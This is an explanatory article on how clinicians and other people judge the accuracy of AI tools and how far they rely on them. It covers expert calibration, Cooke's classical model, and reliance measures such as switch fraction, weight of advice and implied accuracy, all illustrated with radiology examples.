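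The closest clinical evidence concerns ordinary tests. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) surveyed 553 practitioners at US outpatient clinics, who estimated the probability of disease in four written scenarios. They overestimated it before and after learning the test result. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives figures for the senior practitioners, the attending physicians. They put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive chest X-ray, when the evidence supported 46% to 65%, and at 50% after a negative one, when the evidence supported 10% to 19%.

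The physicians therefore overrated positive results and underrated negative ones. By their estimates, a negative X-ray would be right only half the time, compared with 81% to 90% of the time based on the evidence. If radiologists judge AI tools the same way, a hospital that relies on their estimates will check too many films that the tool labels normal.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 US adults online and showed each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which participants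 never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them to tell right answers from wrong ones. A clinician who judges the accuracy of AI-written notes by how thorough they look could make the same mistake. Opening an explanation with "I am not sure" or "I am sure" also affected people's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved when the analysis kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability.

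These results may exaggerate the problem for hospitals. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and the hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence at that level of accuracy. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Clinicians know more about their own field, and the models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old.

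*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports preregistered tests in which current models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. Asking a newer model how sure it is would therefore not reliably show how accurate it is.

Suppose an expert thinks a tool is equally likely to be 95% or 75% accurate at this hospital. The sensible probability that any one output is right is 85%, but the tool will turn out to be right either 95% or 75% of the time, so the expert will look miscalibrated by ten points. More generally, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback on outcomes, people should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. One tool's outputs are not independent for the expert, because they share an accuracy that the expert doesn't know. One bad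 estimate of one tool is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, and testing an expert properly requires questions about several tools or settings.

### Cooke's classical model

It seems natural to give better-calibrated experts more weight, and Roger Cooke's classical model does this by testing them. *Expert elicitation* explains that experts answer the questions under study and a set of seed questions from their own field. The model then scores each expert on calibration and information, and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.

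For each seed question, the expert typically gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between it and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th percentile another 45%, and above that 5%. Call these expected shares p_i and the shares actually observed s_i. The distance between them is

D = Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

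With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. In other words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Three experts who answer ten seed questions about the accuracy of AI tools might do as follows:

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
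|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Careful | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Ranges too narrow | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Too optimistic | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over all plausible values. Halving the width of every range raises it by about 0.7. Suppose the careful expert scores 1.0 for information and the expert with narrow ranges scores 2.0. Multiplying these by their calibration scores of 0.68 and 0.10 gives weights of 0.68 and 0.20, or 77% and 23% of the total. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight, which excludes the optimist.

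The analyst uses these weights to average the remaining experts' probabilities. If the careful expert gives a 5% chance that fewer than 900 of 1,000 "normal" verdicts are right, and the other expert gives 25%, the weighted average is 9.6%. With equal weights it would be 15%.

### Performance weights or equal weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies that used the classical model, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to seed questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights.

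A fairer test would use the questions that the experts were hired to answer, but the true answers to those rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did worse than before, though they still won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They won because their combined ranges were narrower. On calibration alone, equal weights did better. A hospital deciding which films to leave unread should probably care more about calibration, since a narrow range that misses the truth could send sick patients home. (It is also worth knowing that Cooke, who devised the method, is an author of both evaluations.)

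Calibration scores also depend partly on luck. Among perfectly calibrated experts, they are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so two equally good radiologists could score 0.9 and 0.1 by chance. If their information scores were the same, one would get nine times the other's weight. Equal weights avoid this, need no seed questions, and are easier to explain to a consultant whose opinion would otherwise get no weight. But they would give the optimist in the table as much influence as the careful expert.

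A hospital that has seed questions can calculate the result twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how well each expert answered those questions. If the results agree, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If they differ, the organisers can find out which expert is responsible and ask for that person's reasons before deciding. Equal weights are safer when there are only a few seed questions.

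### Past outputs as seed questions

Cooke's method suits AI tools because hospitals can make seed questions from past outputs that they have since checked. Frimley's evaluation would supply several. Experts could be asked how many of the 174 films that the tool flagged the radiologists judged abnormal (62), and how many of the 110 that scored between 0.15 and 0.5 they judged abnormal (2). A hospital would use its own unpublished results, so that nobody could look up the answers, and could get more questions by dividing the results by scanner, age group or type of referral.

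Results from small groups vary by chance. If 2% of films in some score range are abnormal, a batch of 110 could easily contain anywhere from zero to five abnormal films. The instructions should tell experts to make their ranges allow for this variation as well as for doubt about the tool.

An expert's errors on ten questions about the same tool are also not independent. An expert who slightly overrates the tool may miss on all ten in the same direction and lose nearly all their weight for a single mistake. Including questions about results from other tools, sites and years makes the test fairer, provided those cases are similar enough that skill at judging them indicates skill at judging the tool in question.

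These questions test estimates of totals. To learn whether an expert can tell which outputs are wrong, the hospital can show them past outputs one at a time, ask for the probability that each is wrong, and calculate the components of the Brier score. At 45 seconds each, 200 outputs would take two and a half hours. But if the tool is right 99% of the time, only about two of the 200 would be wrong, too few to measure discrimination. The organisers would have to include extra errors and either tell the experts the proportion of errors or adjust for it afterwards. Otherwise, an expert who expects two errors and meets forty will look overconfident, whatever their skill.

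## How reliance is measured from behaviour

An expert who estimates a tool's accuracy well may still follow it when it is wrong. To measure reliance from behaviour, researchers usually compare each person's answers before and after they see the tool's answers, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Reliance inferred from such decisions is called revealed reliance, and the common ways of calculating it can give very different results for the same person.

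### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the tool's / all decisions

Suppose radiologist A reads 200 easy chest films and radiologist B reads 200 difficult ones. For each film, the radiologist decides whether it is normal, sees the tool's classification, and then gives a final answer.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool from the start | 190 | 150 |
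| Disagreed, then switched | 0 | 40 |
| Disagreed and kept own answer | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement fraction | 95% | 95% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 80% |

A agrees with the tool 95% of the time because both are right about the same 190 films. A would have given the same 200 answers without the tool, so A has shown no reliance. B changed 40 answers to match the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first decision and the advice are the same.

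The switch fraction leaves those cases out:

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the tool / decisions that differed from the tool's at first

This separates A from B, but A's figure comes from only ten films. A good reviewer and a good tool rarely disagree, so a hospital may need thousands of films to estimate a switch fraction well. If the two never disagree, the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined.

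Hospitals seldom record a radiologist's answer from before they saw the tool's verdict, since the verdict may appear as soon as they open the film. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid this problem by comparing people who had the tool with people who didn't. Suppose the tool calls a film normal, and 20 of 50 radiologists working without it call the film abnormal. If only 10 of another 50 do so after seeing the tool's verdict, then half of those who would have disagreed with the tool have followed it instead. Where everyone in the unaided group agrees with the tool, Berger and colleagues record zero reliance. This is questionable, because such a case is uninformative but still lowers the average.

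### Following right and wrong advice

A switch can be a correction or a new mistake. Suppose radiologist C reads the same difficult films as B, disagrees with the tool on the same 50, and also switches on 40 of them. The tool is right on 35 of the 50 and wrong on 15.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right | 32 of 35 (91%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Switched when the tool was wrong | 8 of 15 (53%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

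B and C have the same switch fraction, but C follows wrong advice as readily as right advice and would have done equally well by accepting verdicts at random.

Two widely used measures, devised by Schemmer and colleagues and reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), keep these rates apart:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

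relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

B scores 91% on relative AI reliance and 47% on relative self-reliance. B's rate of following wrong advice is 1 minus relative self-reliance, or 53%.

Berger and colleagues convert the same rates into a measure of skill and a measure of habit, using signal detection theory. They call following right advice a hit and following wrong advice a false alarm. Then

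d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The skill of telling right advice from wrong is d′, which is 1.28 for B and 0 for C. The habit is c, which is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it. B and C are both ready accepters, at −0.73 and −0.84.

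Berger and colleagues' data cover about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical, in which dermatologists judged skin lesions and endoscopists judged growths in the colon. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, meaning that people were poor at picking out the advice worth taking and mostly kept their own answers. Giving a first answer may make people more attached to it. The endoscopists judged each video clip without the AI's diagnosis and again with it at least two weeks later, so some of their answers would probably have changed even without the AI's advice.

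Combining the two rates into one score can hide how often people override wrong advice, which matters most to a hospital. When a tool is usually right, people can raise their overall score by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

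Relative self-reliance also leaves out every wrong output on which the reviewer had already made the same mistake. Suppose the tool was wrong on 25 of the difficult films, and B made the same mistake on ten of them before seeing the tool's output. If B never revised those ten, B caught 7 of the 25 errors, a detection rate of 28%, compared with 47% for relative self-reliance.

The gap looks just as large in Berger and colleagues' data. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, but people initially disagreed with a wrong verdict in only 13% of all cases. They kept their own answer in 80% of those disagreements, so they would have caught only about 45% of the AI's errors (0.8 × 13 / 23), assuming they never changed an answer that matched the AI's. A hospital deciding what to review needs the 45% figure but could easily use the 80% by mistake.

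Published rates of "over-reliance" also depend on how the term is defined. An older definition counts a reviewer who independently makes the same mistake as the tool as over-relying on it, but Schemmer and colleagues' definition does not. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition.

### Weight of advice

Some outputs are numbers, such as the diameter of a lung nodule. For these, researchers can measure how far a reviewer moves towards the tool:

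weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A radiologist who measures a nodule at 6 mm, sees the tool's figure of 10 mm and settles on 9 mm has a weight of advice of 0.75. Ignoring the tool scores 0, and adopting its figure scores 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis' review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33 here.) Weight of advice avoids the problem with using agreement to measure reliance. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a person's final estimate may be close to the model's because they revised it a lot or because it was close from the start, and only a large revision produces a high weight.

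We can also read the weight as a belief about the tool. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that a person who gives advice a weight of w, and combines estimates sensibly, treats it as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own first estimate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Our radiologist treats the tool as three times as precise as their own first estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a weight of 0.5 as generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, but by this reasoning that weight is right only when the tool and the reviewer are equally precise.

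The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the tool's. If the radiologist starts at 9.9 mm and the tool's figure is 10 mm, a revision to 10.2 mm gives a weight of 3 and a revision to 9.7 mm gives −2. If the two figures match, the formula divides by zero. Analysts therefore have to drop or trim such cases, which are common when the tool is good.

Different patterns of reliance can produce the same mean weight. A mean of 0.5 could come from a radiologist who always moves halfway towards the tool's measurement, or from one who adopts half its measurements outright and ignores the rest. In the second case, the hospital would want to know which measurements the radiologist adopted.

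### Implied accuracy

Implied accuracy is how accurate a perfect Bayesian would have to believe the tool is to change their mind as much as the reviewer did. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, calculated it for 257 medical students who had to choose among five drugs for each patient. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The model was right on 73% of the questions.

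Call the student's probability for the recommended drug p before the advice and q after it, the tool's accuracy μ, and the number of options n. If the recommended drug is the right one, the tool had a probability μ of recommending it. If some other drug is right, the tool has made an error, which has probability 1 − μ. Khanna and colleagues assume that an error is equally likely to fall on any of the n − 1 wrong options, so the probability of this particular wrong recommendation is (1 − μ)/(n − 1). By Bayes' rule, the odds after the advice are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

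q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × μ(n − 1)/(1 − μ)

Solving for the tool's accuracy gives

μ/(1 − μ) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p × 1/(n − 1)

Khanna and colleagues give the example of a physician who moves from 0.30 to 0.85 on the recommended option. With five options,

μ/(1 − μ) = (0.85/0.15) × (0.70/0.30) × 1/4 = 3.31

μ = 3.31/4.31 = 0.77

The paper gives an implied accuracy of about 0.85 for this case, but its own formula, which is equivalent to the one above, yields 0.77. At 0.85 the physician would be overrating the tool by 12 percentage points, as stated in the paper, but at 0.77 the excess is only about 4. A perfect Bayesian who knew that the tool was 73% accurate would have moved from a probability of 0.30 to 0.82, so the physician's final probability of 0.85 is nearly right. It would have had to reach 0.91 to imply an accuracy of 0.85. The error is in an illustration and need not affect the experiment's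 results, in which students given explanations updated as if the tool were more accurate than it was.

Unlike the switch fraction, implied accuracy can detect reliance when the reviewer and the tool agree from the start. A student who raises the probability of the recommended drug from 70% to 95% hasn't switched, but has an implied accuracy of 67%, because a Bayesian who believed the tool was that accurate would make the same change. If the student leaves the probability unchanged, the implied accuracy is 20%, the accuracy of a tool that picks one of five drugs at random. A hospital that asked radiologist A for probabilities could therefore learn something about A's reliance from the 190 films on which A and the tool agreed.

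The formula's result depends heavily on how the tool's errors are spread. Wrong recommendations in medicine tend to be plausible. If half of the tool's errors in such cases fell on this drug, instead of a quarter, the same move from 0.30 to 0.85 would imply an accuracy of 0.87. The formula also assumes that the tool's errors are independent of the reviewer's. If both have learned from the same misleading textbook, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies, and a reviewer who sensibly moves less will appear to underrate the tool.

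Answers at the extremes also distort the measure. Anyone whose final answer is 100% gets an implied accuracy of 1, whether they started at 1% or 99%, so people who round up to 100% will look more reliant than they are.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

A reviewer might follow the tool too often, or follow it the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong, fails to distinguish these two errors. It can also produce contradictions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet researchers often find that most of such a team's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests it relied on the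 AI too much.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool's recommendation when it differs from their own. The right level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.

Suppose a reviewer and a tool disagree on 100 films. Sixty are clear, and on these the tool is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 10%. The other forty are poor, and on these the tool is right 25% of the time. Each correct final answer earns one point.

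| | Clear films: tool followed | Poor films: tool followed | Reliance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the tool | 0 | 0 | 0% | 36 |
| Always follow the tool | 60 | 40 | 100% | 64 |
| Best policy | 60 | 0 | 60% | 84 |
| Best policy at 80% reliance | 60 | 20 | 80% | 74 |
| Reviewer D | 50 | 30 | 80% | 61 |
| Reviewer E | 40 | 20 | 60% | 58 |

The better of the two fixed rules earns 64 points and the best policy earns 84, so telling the two kinds of film apart is worth 20 points. Guo and colleagues use this gap as the unit for measuring losses:

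reliance loss = (best policy − best policy at the reviewer's own level of reliance) / gap

discrimination loss = (best policy at the reviewer's own level of reliance − reviewer's actual points) / gap

Reviewer D loses 10 points by following the tool too often (a reliance loss of 0.5) and another 13 by following it on the wrong films (a discrimination loss of 0.65). Reviewer E has exactly the right level of reliance, so has no reliance loss, but has a discrimination loss of 1.3 and earns fewer points than D. Both would have done better to follow the tool every time. Telling D to be more sceptical might help, but it would not help E, who needs to know which films the tool handles badly.

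The right level of reliance also depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements the tool says normal and the reviewer says abnormal, and that an unnecessary follow-up counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed abnormality as 20. Following the tool then has an expected harm of 2 units (a 10% chance of a miss), compared with 0.9 for ignoring it (a 90% chance of an unnecessary follow-up). The reviewer should therefore never follow the tool in these disagreements, even though it is right in 90% of them. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would be the same however harmful a miss was.

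Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably overstates that loss because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same answers, who in effect knows in advance when the AI will be right. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser comparison, which groups similar questions together, supports the same conclusions.

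A hospital would face the same difficulty in deciding what a reviewer could reasonably have known. In the table, anyone can see whether a film is clear or poor, but if the tool's errors gave no visible sign, no reviewer could avoid the discrimination loss by paying more attention.

### What reliance measures miss

In an April 2025 position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue that studies of clinical AI pay too much attention to reliance and that the usual experiments miss much of what clinicians gain from decision support. Clinicians may use part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it, without accepting or rejecting the whole. A wrong diagnosis from the tool might still prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. Doctors also use AI explanations to justify decisions to colleagues, which has nothing to do with whether they followed the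 advice.

They also doubt that experiments predict behaviour on the ward. A clinician may consider a tool's advice carefully in a study, then find it unnecessary in practice because it appears only after they have entered the order. The paper is an argument based on its authors' own work and earlier studies, and presents no new measurements. But the objection is serious for a hospital that plans to judge a tool's value by how often staff follow it. A low switch fraction might mean that the tool is useless, or that clinicians use it for something the experiment didn't record.

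The narrower problem of choosing a review threshold still requires an estimate of how often reviewers let wrong outputs through. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 outputs for review, 50 of them wrong, and each review takes 45 seconds, for a total of 12.5 hours. Reviewers with a detection rate of 90% would correct 45 errors, and reviewers with B's rate of 28% would correct 14. The hospital can't tell from the tool's other benefits which figure to expect. Sivaraman and colleagues also don't want to abandon reliance measures entirely. They would prefer to use them in realistic settings, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient.

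A reviewer can accept wrong advice and still order a useful test, which affects how a hospital should count errors. Suppose the tool misses a nodule and the reviewer accepts its "normal" result but books a CT scan because the patient is a heavy smoker. The agreement fraction counts this as following a wrong output. But the patient still gets the scan, so a hospital that cares about missed cancers should count the error as caught.

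## How an announced accuracy figure changes reliance

An obvious way to help reviewers rely on a tool to the right degree is to tell them how accurate it is. Researchers usually call this figure "stated accuracy", which sounds like an expert's own estimate. "Announced accuracy" is clearer, because the figure comes from the tool's supplier and the listener may not believe it. For example, a manufacturer might tell a radiologist that its tool is 95% accurate, while the radiologist privately estimates 85% and follows the tool in only a third of cases where its output differs from their own judgement.

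### The same tool, announced as 60% or 95% accurate

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the experiments that began this line of research, with 3,793 people recruited through a website that offers small paid tasks. Participants read about a real speed dater, including how that person had rated their date, and predicted whether the person wanted a second meeting. They then saw a tool's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

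In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 predictions. Some heard nothing about the tool's accuracy, and the others heard that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw identical predictions, so the announcement alone could explain any difference between these groups. (It was not a lie. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies that all made the same predictions about these 40 dates.)

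People relied slightly more on the tool when the announced accuracy was higher. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that final answers matched the tool's about 75% of the time among people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing, and 80% of the time among those told 90% or 95%. Raising the announced accuracy by 35 points therefore raised agreement by about five points. The response was closer to a single step than a steady slope, since agreement differed little between 60% and 70%, or between 90% and 95%.

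Agreement with the tool understates how much people responded to the announced figure, because it can rise only where the person and the tool differ at first. He et al. put the switch fraction at 30% for people who heard no figure. If 75% of their final answers matched the tool's, they must have agreed with about 64% of its predictions at the start (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.75). With the same initial agreement, people who heard a figure must have switched in about 44% of disagreements to reach 80%.

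Even a rise from 30% to 44% is small compared with what the figures would justify. With two possible answers, exactly one side is right in any disagreement. If the tool is right with probability m, the person with probability h, and their errors are independent, then

chance that the tool is right in a disagreement = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

People are not good at predicting speed dates. In Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, participants got 54% right on the first half of a similar set and 63% on the second. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the formula gives:

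| Announced accuracy | Chance that the tool is right in a disagreement | Best switch fraction | Approximate actual switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | any | 30% |
| 70% | 61% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 86% | 100% | 44% |
| 95% | 93% | 100% | 44% |

The best switch fraction would be lower for people who could tell which of their own answers were likely to be right. But someone who believed the 95% figure would need to be very sure of an answer to justify keeping it, and these participants kept more than half of theirs.

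A hospital therefore cannot assume that reviewers will follow a tool about as often as its published accuracy warrants. Suppose radiologists disagree with a tool on 50 films in 1,000 and respond as these participants did. Announcing an accuracy of 95% instead of 60% would raise the number of times they switch to the tool's reading from 15 to 22, and agreement from 96.5% to 97.2%. The radiologists also cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which films they should switch on.

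### What people see for themselves

Halfway through the first experiment, participants learned how many of the first 20 dates they and the tool had got right. The tool's score was always 80%. After this feedback, the announced figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation between people in how often they switched, down from 6.1% before it.

The second experiment, with 757 people, varied the score that participants saw. Among those who learned that the tool had got everything right, people who had heard an accuracy figure of 90% still relied on it more than people who had heard 60%, but the announcement no longer made a detectable difference among those who learned that it had scored 55%. In the third experiment, 1,042 people heard either 50% or 90%, and the announcement affected reliance even when the tool scored 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the two announced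 figures made the effect easier to detect. The tool's observed score affected reliance whichever figure people had heard.

In the first experiment, agreement with the tool rose in every group after people saw that it had scored 80%, including the groups told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Yin and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the tool's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the rise could have come from tiredness or from getting used to the tool. But in the second experiment, people who were told 90% and then saw a score of 55% did not clearly increase their reliance, even if they had scored lower themselves. That result is hard to explain by tiredness.

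For a hospital, this suggests showing reviewers their own accuracy alongside the tool's. They could first read a batch of past films unaided, as they would for a calibration test, but the batch would have to be larger than 20. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run accuracy of between 56% and 94%, and a tool that is right 90% of the time would score 16 or lower in about one batch in eight. Participants gave a lot of weight to very little evidence, though that could still be sensible where the announced figure comes from very different patients, as it often does in medicine.

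### Adding a confidence score to each prediction

Many tools also give a confidence score, their own estimate of the chance that a particular output is right. Rechkemmer and Yin tested these scores alongside announced accuracy, using the speed-dating task with 1,224 people. Half the participants saw confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and the other half between 80% and 100%. The announced accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the tool's observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%. Participants also estimated the probability that each prediction was right, so the experiment measured estimated accuracy and reliance in the same people.

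The announcement barely changed what people believed. One group's tool got 55% of the first 20 dates right. Before people in that group learned this, hearing an accuracy figure of 90% instead of 60% raised their estimates by 2.7 points and their switch fraction by 5.5 points. The weak response to the announcement is therefore already present in people's beliefs, at least when they also see a confidence score. In the same group, high confidence scores raised estimates by 7.2 points but had no reliable effect on how often people followed the tool.

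After the feedback, the three kinds of information had these effects, in standard deviations:

| | Estimated accuracy | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence scores instead of low | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Announced accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Observed accuracy varied by 40 points and announced accuracy by 30, so the comparison slightly favours observed accuracy. Even per point, though, observed accuracy changed the switch fraction about three times as much as announced accuracy did.

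The first row could mislead anyone who elicits probabilities. A hospital that asked these participants how likely each prediction was to be right would conclude that the confidence scores had increased reliance, when the participants' behaviour had hardly changed. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may have anchored on the confidence score because it was on the same scale as their answer. Or they may change their behaviour only once their estimate passes some threshold, so that a rise from, say, 60% to 67% has no effect on what they do.

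The experiment compared people who saw only high confidence scores with people who saw only low ones, whereas a reviewer would normally see both from the same tool. It therefore doesn't show that confidence scores are useless for choosing which outputs to follow. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people did switch more often to predictions with high confidence scores.

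### Judging a tool by whether it agrees

Reviewers often get little feedback on a tool's accuracy, but they can see immediately whether it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people treat a model's agreement with them as a sign of its accuracy.

They first ran a pilot study to find 20 speed dates on which people were confident and mostly gave the same answer. That answer was right for 14 of the dates and wrong for six. They then assigned 301 new participants to one of three tools, all of which got 14 of the 20 right:

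| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the tool right | Only the person right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement tool | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium-agreement tool | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| Low-agreement tool | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 40% |

(The table assumes a participant who always gives the usual answer. Actual agreement averaged 90%, 67% and 45%.)

All participants then saw the same predictions for ten harder dates. Those who had used the high-agreement tool switched to the tool's answers more often, by about half a standard deviation, than those who had used the low-agreement tool. They also thought the tool more accurate, and their final answers matched its predictions more often even when those were wrong. Yet on the first 20 dates, the low-agreement tool could have corrected all six of the usual mistakes, and the high-agreement tool none of them.

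A little algebra shows why agreement is misleading here. Let j be the share of cases on which the reviewer and the tool are both wrong. With two possible answers,

agreement = h + m − 1 + 2j

so the tool's accuracy is

m = agreement + 1 − h − 2j

Shared errors count as agreement, so they make the tool look better than it is. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of films and agrees with the tool on 95%. If the two never make the same mistake, the tool is right every time (m = 0.95 + 1 − 0.95 − 0 = 1). If the tool repeats all the radiologist's mistakes, it is right on only 90% of films (m = 1 − 2 × 0.05). The radiologist cannot tell these cases apart by counting agreements without knowing which agreements are shared errors. Shared errors are likely if the tool was trained on radiologists' reports, or if both tend to misread the same part of the image.

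Agreement between a reviewer and the tool is more useful when their errors are independent, but only if the reviewer is good at the task. If the tool's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its rate of agreement rises by 18 percentage points with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, but by only four with one who is right 60% of the time.

Telling people a tool's overall accuracy seems to weaken the effect of past agreement on their reliance. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the tool had got either 50% or 80% of the first 20 dates right. People relied on the tool more when the score was higher, and past agreement had no clear overall effect. But people who saw the 80% score still thought a tool that had agreed with them was more competent and reliable.

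A third experiment looked at how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the tool. Confident disagreements reduced reliance when people had also felt sure on the dates where they agreed with the tool, but made no significant difference when they had felt unsure on those dates. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a task may give too little weight to a tool contradicting something they do know. This is the weakest of the three results, because the groups ended up with different levels of agreement and the analysis dropped 94 of the 402 participants to make them comparable. Dropping them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

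### Explaining the figure better

People may respond weakly to a percentage because they don't grasp what it means. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a tool's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw that the tool was 75% accurate, and a third saw the advice, this figure and an analogy, such as "about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast".

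Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed reliance. People who saw an analogy got 48% of their decisions right, compared with 54% for those who saw only the advice and 55% for those who saw the plain figure. The tool was right on seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have done better by accepting its advice every time.

People who were familiar with the subject of their analogy said they understood the tool better, but nobody tested whether they did. Some participants who disliked the analogies said that the percentage was already clear enough. He and colleagues think the more likely problem is that people overestimated their own skill, though they did not measure this directly. That explanation would fit the effect of showing people their own scores in the speed-dating experiments.

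The loan study's null result is compatible with the earlier findings. Its announced accuracy of 75% is close to the 70% that made no difference in the speed-dating experiment. The study was also designed to detect an effect that accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, while the whole range of announcements in the first speed-dating experiment accounted for only 3.6% of the variation in agreement. In a follow-up with 248 people, reliance was much the same whichever of three analogies they saw. Every group saw an analogy, so the follow-up could not show whether analogies help.

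### From speed dates to chest films

Three of the four papers used the same speed-dating task and share an author, Ming Yin, so these experiments are not fully independent. All the participants were lay people choosing between two answers, and a mistake cost them at most a small amount of money. In the first experiment, a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect on reliance, but that is weak evidence about decisions where a mistake could mean a missed cancer.

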